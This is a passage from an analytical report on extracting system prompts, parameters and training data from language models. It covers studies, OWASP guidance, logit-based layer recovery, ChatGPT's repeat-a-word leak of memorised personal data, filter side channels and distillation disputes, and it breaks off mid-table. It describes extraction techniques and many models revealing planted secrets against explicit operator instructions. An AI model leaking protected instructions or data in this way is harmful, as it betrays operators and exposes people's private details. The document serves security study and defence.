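Zheng and colleagues gave four models known prompts with three levels of protection and measured how closely the extracted text matched the true prompt.

| Protection in the prompt | Average similarity to the true prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.719 |
| An instruction not to share it | 0.676 |
| A description of all the known techniques | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced the average similarity score by 6.0%, and the detailed one reduced it by 18.4%. These percentages don't measure how many prompts stayed secret. With Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly raised the score.

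It's also unclear how much of the 0.719 represents leakage. The researchers wrote the test prompts from what the same models had said about themselves in the earlier experiment, and filled them with general principles and common refusals. A model could therefore score well by describing how it normally behaves, even if it revealed nothing from the prompt. *Just Ask* doesn't report how the same model scores on the same questions without the prompt, which could be subtracted to estimate the leakage.

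#### How similarity scores mislead

Even a text that means the opposite of the true prompt can get a high similarity score. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an assistant to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the assistant to refuse all three tasks scored 97 out of 100 on one common measure, while a version that kept the meaning but changed the wording and layout scored 87. On a measure that counts shared sequences of words, the refusing version scored 84 and the reworded one 27.

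Li and colleagues prefer to count how many of the prompt's important terms an attacker recovers, such as the names of its tools. Their method recovered an average of 31% of these terms from GPT-4o across 150 prompts, which ranged from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. Earlier methods did worse. Extraction was harder when prompts were longer and when the service hid its intermediate steps from users.

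Their measure has a weakness too, because it doesn't penalise additions. In one test, the true prompt described a warehouse assistant that checks stock, predicts demand and reorders goods. The extracted version got all of this right and scored 100%, but it also made the assistant responsible for supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance, which the true prompt doesn't mention. Someone who saw only the extracted version couldn't tell the real duties from the invented ones.

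### Secrets that someone can check

One way to check that an extraction is real is to plant a secret that no model could invent. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random code of 16 letters and digits into a system prompt, with an explicit order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get the code from each of the 363 text models that OpenRouter listed on 6 October 2026. An extraction counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ such codes, so guessing the right one is practically impossible.

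The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82%. Another 17 couldn't be tested, for example because they were no longer available, and 50 answered without revealing the code. Serpa and colleagues take a success to show that a model put a user's request above an explicit system instruction at least once, and a failure to show only that their attempts didn't work. More than half of the successes involved a language other than English, usually French, but this is weak evidence that French is especially effective. The first technique they tried used translation, and each model left the queue once it revealed its code, so they tried the later techniques only on the more resistant models.

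The random code makes it clear whether a leak happened, but it also makes the test somewhat less realistic. A model may be less likely to reveal something labelled as a password or a medical record than a string with no stated meaning. Companies also usually worry about the whole prompt, not just one string in it.

Yang and colleagues tested 200 real applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze, and submitted each query ten times. Where they could reach the developer, they asked whether the output was the true prompt. Otherwise, they required consistent content in at least seven of the ten replies and independent confirmation by two researchers. This again relies on agreement among replies, but the evidence is stronger here than for a bare interface because developers on these platforms build their applications largely by writing system prompts.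 Depending on the platform, 81% to 94% of applications leaked their prompts.

Hobbyists and researchers who collect leaked prompts also have difficulty confirming that an extracted prompt is real. According to *AISPA* (2026), an audit of such prompts, the maintainers of these collections repeat an extraction in separate conversations and check that the result is consistent and plausible for the product. *AISPA* also compared six collections, but 38 prompts appeared in only one of them and couldn't be checked this way. A mismatch between collections doesn't prove that one is false, because they may include different parts of the same prompt. Two collections may also agree because they copied from the same source.

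### One prompt, two routes

Researchers can rarely compare a model's account of its prompt with the actual text, but Zheng and colleagues could do so for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Code consists of a main agent and several subagents, each with its own prompt. The main agent disclosed its instructions when the researchers asked, then helped them get the subagents' instructions. The prompts are also included in the software that users install, and a company called Piebald AI had extracted and published them from there. For the subagent that searches through code, the version the researchers obtained and the published one had a similarity score of 0.94. The wording differed, but both banned creating, changing or deleting files.

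| | Asking the model | Unpacking the software |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The model's input | A file on the user's own computer |
| What it depends on | The model's willingness to describe its instructions | Anthropic's decision to put the prompts in the file |
| Result | A close paraphrase | The text itself |
| Repair | Training, or a filter | Keeping the prompts on Anthropic's servers |
| If Anthropic swapped in a model that never discloses prompts | It would fail | It would still work |

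The routes in both columns target the same asset, so the asset test would classify both as attacks on the prompt. Only the route in the left column involves the model, so we can't tell from "someone extracted Claude Code's system prompt" whether the model did anything wrong.

### Is extraction an adversarial attack?

Anyone who calls extraction an attack on the model must claim that the prompt was secret, that the model was meant to keep it secret, that the model failed to do so, and that the failure shows a weakness in the model. Each of these claims is false or doubtful in some of the cases above.

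#### Was the prompt secret?

The strongest challenge comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation whose lists of common software risks many companies use. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as secret or rely on it to enforce security. The real mistake is to put a password in the prompt, or to make a rule there the only thing that stops customers from seeing one another's orders. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules just by using the application. For example, a customer of the garden shop who asks for a refund on day 31 will learn about the thirty-day rule without extracting the prompt.

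Some developers have published their prompts. xAI put Grok's on GitHub, and a version of Claude 3's was already public when Zhang and colleagues extracted it, so they could check their method against it. Getting a model to repeat a published prompt doesn't violate a confidentiality policy, so it isn't an attack under Shirey's definition, whatever the technique.

But many developers don't follow OWASP's advice. Among the applications that leaked in the study by Yang and colleagues, about 52% had prompts that forbade disclosure, and some of the prompts were marked confidential. Even if a system prompt is the wrong place to keep a secret, its contents are still secret under the owner's policy. xAI and Anthropic have shown by publishing prompts that a company can choose to do without secrecy, but the garden shop can still choose to keep its own prompt secret.

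The shop may also have better reasons than xAI or Anthropic to keep its prompt secret. Those companies sell access to models that cost a great deal to train, and a competitor can't copy a model from its prompt. A company that builds its product on a rented model may have little to protect besides the prompt. Zhang and colleagues call the prompt the "secret sauce" of many such products and note that people buy and sell prompts on online marketplaces. They also showed that an attacker who has a prompt can often work out which model it runs on by trying it on several models and seeing which one behaves most like the service. With six candidates, this identified the right model 72% of the time. Someone who knows both the prompt and the model can reproduce much of the product without copying the model itself. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor over alleged attempts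 to extract its prompt.

A leaked prompt may also help with later attacks. Yang and colleagues found access credentials in 1.6% of the leaked prompts, including a travel planner's key for a mapping service. Another 0.8% contained rules for recognising jailbreaks and injections, which could help an attacker avoid triggering them. Li and colleagues tried to measure this benefit by running prompt injections with and without the extracted prompt. Even the least useful extraction method increased the success rate on chatbots by 6.67 percentage points. However, the two versions of the injection also differed in other wording, so the extracted prompt may not account for the whole increase.

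Both replies show that a leak can do harm, but the system prompt is still not a safe place for a secret. OWASP doesn't deny the harm. It says the developer's mistake was putting the secret in the prompt.

#### Was the model meant to keep it?

A prompt can be valuable to its owner even when the model has no reason to withhold it. Many of the prompts Zhang and colleagues used were ordinary requests, such as one for a haiku about a programming language. A model that repeats such a prompt on request is doing what the user wants, and unless the owner told it not to, it's hard to see what rule it broke. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point when they describe systems like Claude Code as transparent "when prompt confidentiality is not explicitly enforced".

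The instruction in the experiment by Serpa and colleagues leaves no such doubt, since it ruled out even hints, translations and games. The garden shop's prompt is an intermediate case, because it told the assistant to keep quiet about the sale but not about the rest of the prompt. A model that recites the thirty-day rule and leaves out the sale date has followed its instructions, but a study that scores similarity to the whole prompt would probably count this as a successful extraction.

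#### Did the model fail?

The table applies these questions to the cases.

| Case | Secret under the owner's policy | Model told to keep it | Text matches the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code, Serpa and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, exactly, for 296 models |
| Real applications that forbade disclosure, Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Grok's published prompt | No | Irrelevant | Closely |
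| Claude Code's search subagent | Doubtful, since every user has the file | Apparently not | Closely |
| The other models in *Just Ask* | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row contains 40 of the 41 models behind the 100% figure. That figure may be right for some of them, but it doesn't show that all of them failed to protect a secret. The results for real applications are less certain than those for the random code, but ten repeated replies, two reviewers and some confirmation from developers make widespread mistakes unlikely.

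#### Does the failure show a weakness in the model?

Only the first two rows show a failure that needs explaining. In both, the input contained a clear instruction from the operator and a conflicting request from a user, and the model followed the user. Like the sad story that got a customer an undeserved refund, this was an attack on the model if the provider had trained it to put the operator's instructions first. The result is also easier to check than that of most jailbreaks.

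A defender of OWASP's position can answer that the failure of 296 out of 363 models is evidence about the technology, and that a developer who relies on it for secrecy has made a design error. That may well be true, but it doesn't conflict with the previous paragraph, because what the developer should have done is a separate question from whether the model failed to follow its instructions. The swap test gives the same result as it did for the planted review. The attack works on most models, but it does damage only in a product that put something secret in the input.

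Serpa and colleagues point out that researchers only recently formalised the idea that models should give system prompts priority, and that not every model is trained to do so. Their list included inexpensive role-play models whose developers may never have promised this. When one of these models reveals the code, the operator has chosen an unsuitable model, but it's less clear that the model itself is flawed.

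#### What would stop a leak

Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, show that models can learn to refuse a familiar request for their system instructions but still comply with an equivalent one. They wrote 80 system instructions containing confidential details and kept the 46 that all seven models they tested protected against a direct request. When they asked for the same material as a formatting task, the models disclosed at least part of it more than 70% of the time for some kinds of format.

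Sahu and colleagues then had another language model reword the system instructions, and leakage fell without retraining. So an operator can make a weakness in the model's parameters less serious by changing the prompt. The model that reworded the instructions also judged whether they leaked, so a separate judge would make this result more convincing.

Other defences don't rely on the model to keep its prompt secret. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads a user's messages before the model does. It checks each message both on its own and in relation to others in the conversation, because an attacker can spread an extraction over several harmless-looking questions. Against two automated attacks that adapted to its refusals, the filter kept exact leaks to 1% or less and partial leaks to between 1% and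 9%. It wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless messages. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who split their questions among several accounts, and they say that a drop in measured leakage doesn't prove the prompt is secure.

Yang and colleagues instead add a short series of trained numbers to the model's input, after the confidentiality instruction, to keep the model's attention on that instruction. In their tests, this method resisted extraction about as well as the strongest existing defences and interfered much less with normal answers. But computing the numbers requires access to the model's parameters, so only the provider could use this defence, not the garden shop.

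A simpler option, which follows from OWASP's advice, is for the shop to leave the date of the sale out of the system prompt until the sale begins, since the assistant doesn't need it before then. If the shop's server adds that line on the morning of 1 March, a rival who extracts the whole prompt in February won't find it.

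## Extracting parameters and training data

A model can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of its input. Its parameters and training data are not, but outsiders have recovered some of both by sending queries and studying the answers. They could recover parameters even when the model made no mistakes.

### Recovering a layer from its scores

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's language models through the company's programming interface. In such a model, the earlier layers turn the input x into a hidden vector g(x), which is a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

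z = W·g(x).

W has one row per token in the vocabulary and h columns, and h is much smaller than the number of tokens. In LLaMA 7B, for example, 4,096 hidden numbers determine 32,000 scores, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden vector of length two. An attacker who doesn't know this length sends three prompts and gets these scores.

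| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Second prompt | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Third prompt | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first. The attacker could work this out from tokens 1 and 2 alone and then correctly predict the other three scores, which would be very unlikely if the five scores could vary freely. Every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two rows. The rank of the table (the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others) therefore stays at two, the hidden length, however many prompts the attacker sends.

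The scores also reveal W, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix. The toy model's W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1), and the first two prompts produced the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). If the attacker writes the first two rows of scores as columns, the result is W·G, where G is the two-by-two matrix with those hidden vectors as its columns. The attacker doesn't know G, and no query can reveal it, because a model with the matrix W·G and the hidden vectors G⁻¹·g(x) would return the same scores.

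With a real model, rounding errors keep any row from being an exact combination of the others, so Carlini and colleagues computed the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sharp drop. They tested this on six models with published parameters, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true hidden length. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and then found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

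#### Scores that the interface did not show

No commercial interface they knew of returned every score. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature developers use to control what a model writes. An attacker could use a large enough bias to push any four tokens into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely.

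A token's log probability is its score minus a term that is the same for every token in that reply. Subtracting one log probability from another cancels this term, and correcting for the known bias then gives the difference between the two original scores. At four tokens per query, getting one complete set of scores for a 100,000-token vocabulary takes 25,000 queries. The attacker needs more than h such sets to find the hidden length, but each set can cover only a subset of the vocabulary, as long as that subset has more than h tokens.

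| OpenAI model | Hidden length | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that all five lengths were correct. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices were nearly identical to the real ones once the researchers allowed for G. They did not try to recover W from the other three models, so the often-quoted $2,000 is the estimated cost of an attack that nobody carried out.

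W is also only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract parameters beyond this layer, because the rest of the network isn't linear. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing this layer.

#### Where the opening was

The attacker extracted secret information from the model through a feature of the interface. The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that the attack worked only because a few providers offered the bias setting. Anthropic had never offered it and was not vulnerable. The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine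 the bias with log probabilities, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Neither company needed to retrain a model to make the change.

The model computed every score correctly during the attack, and a model that refused every harmful request would have leaked W just as readily. The necessary flaw was the decision to let strangers both set biases and read log probabilities. The narrow hidden vector also made the leak possible, and Carlini and colleagues list a redesigned last layer among the possible defences, though they consider it inefficient. But the hidden vector worked as its designers intended, so it doesn't count as a flaw under the flaw test.

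### The same leak as an auditing tool

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same leak at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (logits are the raw scores). They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden length was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the length look greater. Carlini and colleagues agreed not to publish the length they found, so their results can't confirm this guess.

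Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could do with the leak. Every score vector a model can produce is a combination of the columns of W, and two models are very unlikely to have the same set of combinations by accident, so the set serves as a signature. A company that rents its model, like the garden shop, could use the signature to check whether the provider had quietly changed the model.

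| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same scores, same signature | No update |
| Different scores, same signature | A new hidden prompt, or retraining of part of the model |
| Different signature | Retraining of the whole model |

The signature could also expose a company that sells someone else's published model in breach of its licence, although slight retraining might avoid detection. Finlayson and colleagues prefer to call the leak a feature, and they don't think providers need to change their interfaces because of it.

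The two teams used nearly the same mathematics, but one called it an attack and the other recommended it to customers. They mostly agree about the danger, since neither thinks a competitor could rebuild a model from its last layer. Whether a customer who uses the method is attacking the provider depends on the provider's policy. A provider may want to keep its model's size secret, but a customer may have a good reason to find out which model they are paying for.

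Even when customers see only the highest scores, those scores may reveal information that the model computed while processing a particular input, rather than its parameters. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 scores still allow better-than-chance predictions of attributes that the query didn't ask about.

### Training data that ChatGPT repeated

A model's parameters sometimes store passages of its training data word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues distinguished two ways to measure this memorisation in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). A passage is discoverable if the model completes it when given the real text that precedes it. It is extractable if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it.

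OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers built a nine-terabyte collection of public web text and compared the model's output with it. They counted output as copied if at least 50 tokens in a row matched the collection. They chose this length by checking news articles written after the largest public training sets were created, finding no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubling that number.

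An older extraction method asks a model to continue random snippets of text. With this method, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output was copied from its training data, compared with at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. ChatGPT therefore seemed unusually resistant to extraction.

The researchers then found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word many times could make it stop repeating the word and produce unrelated text, some of it copied from training data. This raised the rate of copying about 150-fold, to roughly 3% of the output, and to more than 5% in the strongest configuration. With about $200 of queries, they recovered over 10,000 different passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

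These counts are probably too low. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found that 150 were copied, but they had identified only 70 using their collection. They also estimated that a larger budget could yield hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, but they assumed that ChatGPT would behave like a much smaller model for which they had far more output.

The experiment showed that ChatGPT could reveal what OpenAI had trained it on, and that it could repeat a person's contact details to someone who had never seen the original web page. It did not show that ChatGPT revealed anyone's unpublished documents, because the method can confirm a copy only if the text is already public. The same weakness would be a greater risk for a company that trained a model on its customers' private emails.

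Unlike the models that leaked W, ChatGPT misbehaved. It stopped doing what the user had asked and recited text that its developer didn't want it to, so by the flaw test this was an attack on the model. The attack also seems to have been specific to this model, since the researchers did not get it to work on any other commercial model they tested.

#### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

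The researchers distinguish patching the exploit from fixing the vulnerability. The exploit was the request for endless repetition, which OpenAI could stop by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering them out. The vulnerability is that the model has memorised training data and can be pushed out of its usual conversational behaviour. A prompt without a repeated word might exploit the same vulnerability.

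Shirey's vocabulary includes the same distinction, but it is harder to apply to a model than to ordinary software. A programmer can read the code that builds a database command and see whether a repair works, but nobody can read a model's parameters this way. A developer who blocks one exploit may therefore not know whether the underlying weakness remains.

Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest memorised passages that ChatGPT had reproduced, gave it the beginning of each one, and asked it for the next 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75% from the same beginnings. ChatGPT had already reproduced these passages, so the training that turned it into a chat assistant had made the memorised text harder to extract without removing it.

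A developer could therefore check a repair by running the completion test before and after it on a version of the model without this chat training. The model will complete fewer passages after the repair if it reduces memorisation, and the same number if it is only a patch. Outsiders usually can't run this test, because companies rarely publish the earlier versions of their chat models.

Fixing the vulnerability is difficult. Developers commonly remove duplicates from the training data, since models are more likely to memorise text that appears in it repeatedly. Nasr and colleagues found that this only slightly reduced the total amount they could extract from Pythia, a family of open models. Developers also wouldn't want to remove all memorised text. ChatGPT recited the whole of "The Raven", for example, and many users would be glad to have a model that can do that.

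*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier studies that the average rate of memorisation can look low while models disproportionately memorise unique, rare or unusually formatted text, such as phone numbers and email addresses. A low average is therefore weak evidence that a particular person's details are safe.

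A model's output can also reveal private information that was never in its training data. Some providers hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes recovering this hidden text from real sessions that people had published online. Some of it contained access credentials that users had given the model in its input, so removing every memorised passage from the model's parameters would not have prevented the leak.

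### Filters that leak what they protect

A model may recite its training data, so a provider might add a filter that blocks any output matching that data. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has such a filter. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this filter can reveal the training data it is meant to hide.

In cryptography, a side channel is a leak of information through how a system is implemented, such as the time a computer takes to decrypt a message. Debenedetti and colleagues use the term for parts of a machine learning system that let an attacker learn much more than the model alone would reveal. Their attacks require only querying the system and, in some cases, adding a few items to its training data.

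If a filter blocks everything in the training data, an attacker can use it to test whether a particular passage was included. The attacker arranges the input so that the model is almost certain to produce the passage. If the passage appears, the model was not trained on it. If it doesn't appear, the filter probably blocked it, which means it was in the training data.

The researchers used this method to estimate when GitHub collected Copilot's training data. They tested pieces of code that programmers had added to a public project on known dates. With the filter on, Copilot could produce every piece they tested that was added after October 2021, which suggests that the collection ended then. It could also produce some earlier pieces, probably because the real filter matches text only approximately.

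In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of open models. They added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list of forbidden text, but did not train the model on them. By testing possible continuations one token at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 queries. The model could not have memorised the keys, so all the information about them came from the filter.

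The asset and the flaw were therefore both in the product, even though every query went through the model, so retraining the model would not have helped. Switching off the filter would have stopped this leak, but a model that had memorised the keys might then output them. The experiment assumed a perfect filter that was always on and an attacker who knew how each key's file began, so it shows that such a leak is possible but does not measure how much real filters leak.

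#### A guarantee for the wrong dataset

Filters that clean the training data can also leak information. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who studies the finished model can learn little about whether a given record was in the data.

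Debenedetti and colleagues combined this kind of training with a program that removes near-duplicates. They planted 256 pictures in the data that were all similar to one target picture but not to each other. The program removed the planted pictures as duplicates if the target was present and kept them if it was absent. One record in the collected data thus changed 256 records in the training data. The theoretical guarantee was ε = 1, but the researchers measured at least 7.5 for the whole system, which corresponds to a factor of about 1,800.

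The theory correctly described the effect of changing one record after duplicates are removed, but people care about the effect of including their picture in the data a company collects. As with Magika's 90%, the number was correct for one component but misleading about the whole system.

#### When a defence reveals other people's queries

Some defences look for attackers who send many similar inputs while searching for one that fools the model. An attacker can avoid such a defence by spreading the inputs over several accounts, so one design compares each new input with those from all users. But if the system rejects an input because somebody else has already sent a similar one, the rejection reveals what that person sent. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 1,000 images that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't, and told them apart without error.

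The garden shop would face the same choice if it locked out customers who kept trying new stories to get a refund. Comparing each message only with the same customer's earlier ones could give a customer with ten accounts ten times as many attempts. If the shop compared messages across all customers, someone could find out whether a neighbour had already complained about a particular broken rake. The researchers suggest that requiring a randomly chosen number of similar inputs before rejecting one might help, but they did not test this.

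### Copying a model through its answers

Carlini and colleagues recovered exact parameters that were of little use by themselves. A competitor would usually prefer a model that performs as well as the original, whatever its parameters. To get one, the competitor can send the original many prompts x₁, x₂, …, record the answers y₁, y₂, …, and train its own model f′ to minimise the total difference between f′(xᵢ) and yᵢ. This is distillation without permission, the form of model extraction that copies behaviour.

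"Model extraction" can refer to recovering a model's parameters or copying its behaviour, so readers can easily confuse the two. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues on commercial models as evidence that outsiders can copy a model's general abilities. But recovering W gives an attacker none of them, because the layers that compute g(x) are missing. Distillation may give a competitor many of these abilities without revealing any parameters. Zhao and colleagues themselves call it impractical to recover all the parameters of a multibillion-parameter model.

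In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic prohibits the use of its services in China, so by Anthropic's account the companies had no right to access Claude at all.

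These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. Anthropic also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, and says AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. The answer can't be determined from the number of exchanges, because a large customer might also send millions of prompts.

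#### Is it an attack on the model?

Suppose Claude answered all 16 million prompts as Anthropic had trained it to, and no answer was wrong, forbidden or unusual for an ordinary customer to receive. By the flaw test, the model did not fail, though the checks on who could open an account may have. The swap test also points away from the model, since any model with useful answers is worth copying. Only the asset test points to the model, because the copy reduces the original's commercial value.

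Whether copying the model was an attack depends on how the copier obtained the answers. The table compares three ways to collect the same prompts and answers, all of which would produce the same copy.

| Who collects the answers | Do the provider's terms allow it? | Does the collector get past a security control? | Attack under Shirey's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider, to train a smaller model | Yes | No | No |
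| A customer with one honest account | No | No | Doubtful |
| A competitor with thousands of false accounts | No | Yes | Yes |

Shirey's definition requires an attempt to get past a system's security services as well as a violation of its policy. The customer in the second row broke a contract, but it isn't clear that they got past any security service. If breaking the terms of service were enough, the pupil who used the garden shop's assistant to write an essay would also be an attacker.

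A provider could reply that this definition is too narrow for a product whose answers contain most of its value. Someone who photographs every page of a book in a shop harms the publisher without breaking in. Such harm is a good reason for providers to ban copying and enforce the ban, and perhaps for courts to award damages, but it doesn't show that the model has a weakness that retraining should remove. Training a model to give less informative answers could make it harder to copy, but honest customers would get those answers too.

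If Anthropic's description is accurate, its case is an attack under Shirey's definition because the attackers used false accounts. They targeted the product's access controls to take the model's abilities.

### What a leak shows about robustness

A breach of a model's confidentiality, or the absence of one, does not in itself show how reliable the model's answers are under attack. A classifier could recognise every altered stop sign correctly and still leak the parameters of its last layer through its scores. Another could be easy to fool but leak nothing because it runs on a computer that no outsider can reach.

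ChatGPT's recitation is different because the leak was itself a failure of trained behaviour. The chat training appeared to keep the model from reciting memorised text, and it worked for ordinary prompts, but a strange prompt still made the model recite. The leak is evidence that this one property was not robust, but it gives little evidence about others, such as whether the model would refuse to help with a weapon.

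A leak can also make later attacks easier. Stolen parameters give an attacker white-box access, and a distilled copy can serve as a substitute for the original, as with Proofpoint's spam classifier. Zhao and colleagues report that earlier research found such copies have similar weaknesses to the original. Learning only that a hidden vector has 2,048 entries helps an attacker much less.

If testers gave their attackers a model's parameters, the robustness result still holds after someone steals those parameters. The attackers in the test of Gmail's defended version of Magika had only substitute models, so that result would not apply to someone with the stolen parameters.

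## Where standards, bug bounties and laws draw the line

Standards bodies, companies that pay for bug reports, legislators and courts tend to classify attacks by what the attacker gained, whether the attacker had permission, or whether anyone can fix the problem, so they often classify the same act differently. They seldom ask whether the flaw was in the model or in the product around it. Four acts against the garden shop's assistant show most of the differences: a customer jailbreaks it in his own conversation, a rival plants a review that misleads other customers, someone extracts the system prompt, and someone steals the model's parameters.

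### Standards

In NIST's terminology, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker can control. The goal may be to violate availability, integrity or privacy, or to enable misuse. The attacker may control training data, the model itself, the queries, or outside material that the model will read. Sorting by goal resembles the asset test and sorting by control resembles the entry test, but neither identifies the flaw.

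Under this scheme, the customer's jailbreak is a misuse attack, and prompt extraction is a privacy attack. The planted review could belong to several categories, depending on its effect. It violates integrity if it makes the assistant recommend a rival, and it compromises privacy if it makes the assistant reveal a customer's address. Stealing parameters is a privacy attack if the thief works them out from the model's answers. Copying them from a badly protected server is an attack on the platform, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

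Their misuse category covers getting around both the product's system prompt and the model's safety training. A customer who gets past the shop's gardening-only rule and one who gets past the provider's trained refusal to discuss explosives therefore both count as misusing the model. The category also includes retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing, because this removes the owner's restriction. That case was hard to fit under the definition of a jailbreak as an input.

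The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It lists jailbreaks, prompt injection, prompt extraction and model extraction alongside ordinary techniques such as using someone else's account. This suits investigators because a single incident may involve several techniques. If a rival logs in to the shop's dashboard with a stolen password and then copies the system prompt, an investigator can record both steps. But recording what the rival did doesn't determine which component failed.

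Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) comes closer to making that distinction. For each type of deliberate attack, it notes whether the attacker violates a traditional notion of authorised access. Exploiting a flaw in a software library violates it, but altering an image to fool a classifier or copying a model through its answers does not, because the attacker sends input that the service accepts from any user. This separates attacks that better passwords and permissions might stop from attacks that would succeed even if every access control worked.

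This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between model and product. An attacker needs no unauthorised access to submit the photograph that becomes a rifle when the product shrinks it, yet the flaw is in the product's preprocessing, not the model. Prompt injection, which became a common concern only after 2019, is harder to classify. The rival is allowed to post a review, and the assistant is allowed to look up a customer's address. Each access control works as intended, but the rival may still obtain an address he had no permission to see.

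### Vulnerability records

Two public records describe the weakness behind adversarial examples, but they locate it differently. One of them, CWE-1039, places it in the product. CWE-1039 is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard list of software weaknesses, which MITRE also maintains. It describes a product that relies on an automated recognition mechanism, such as an image classifier, and doesn't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it.

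In 2020, by contrast, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities, stated in note VU#425163 that classifiers trained by gradient descent are vulnerable to attackers who can influence the classifiers' inputs. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error. The note therefore applies to a class of trained models, whatever products they are in.

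Magika, the file-type detector that Gmail used, fits both the CERT/CC note and CWE-1039. Under the CERT/CC note, Magika was vulnerable as soon as Google had trained it, even if someone used it only to sort old documents. Under CWE-1039, the weakness arose when Gmail began to rely on Magika's answers to choose a malware scanner. Both views are reasonable because the attack on Gmail needed Magika's error and Gmail's reliance on it. CWE-1039 is more useful to an engineering team, which can change how its product handles a classifier's mistakes. The CERT/CC note explains more about the cause, but no single company can fix every classifier trained by gradient descent.

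### What bug bounties pay for

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its products. These programmes need detailed rules about what counts, because people whose reports don't qualify will want to know why. Google's 2023 criteria for its AI products cover all four acts. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic limits its public programme to flaws in its infrastructure and code, but runs a separate one for jailbreaks.

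| Act | Vassilev and colleagues | Google, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in one's own session | Misuse | Excluded | Excluded, apart from private campaigns | Separate programme only |
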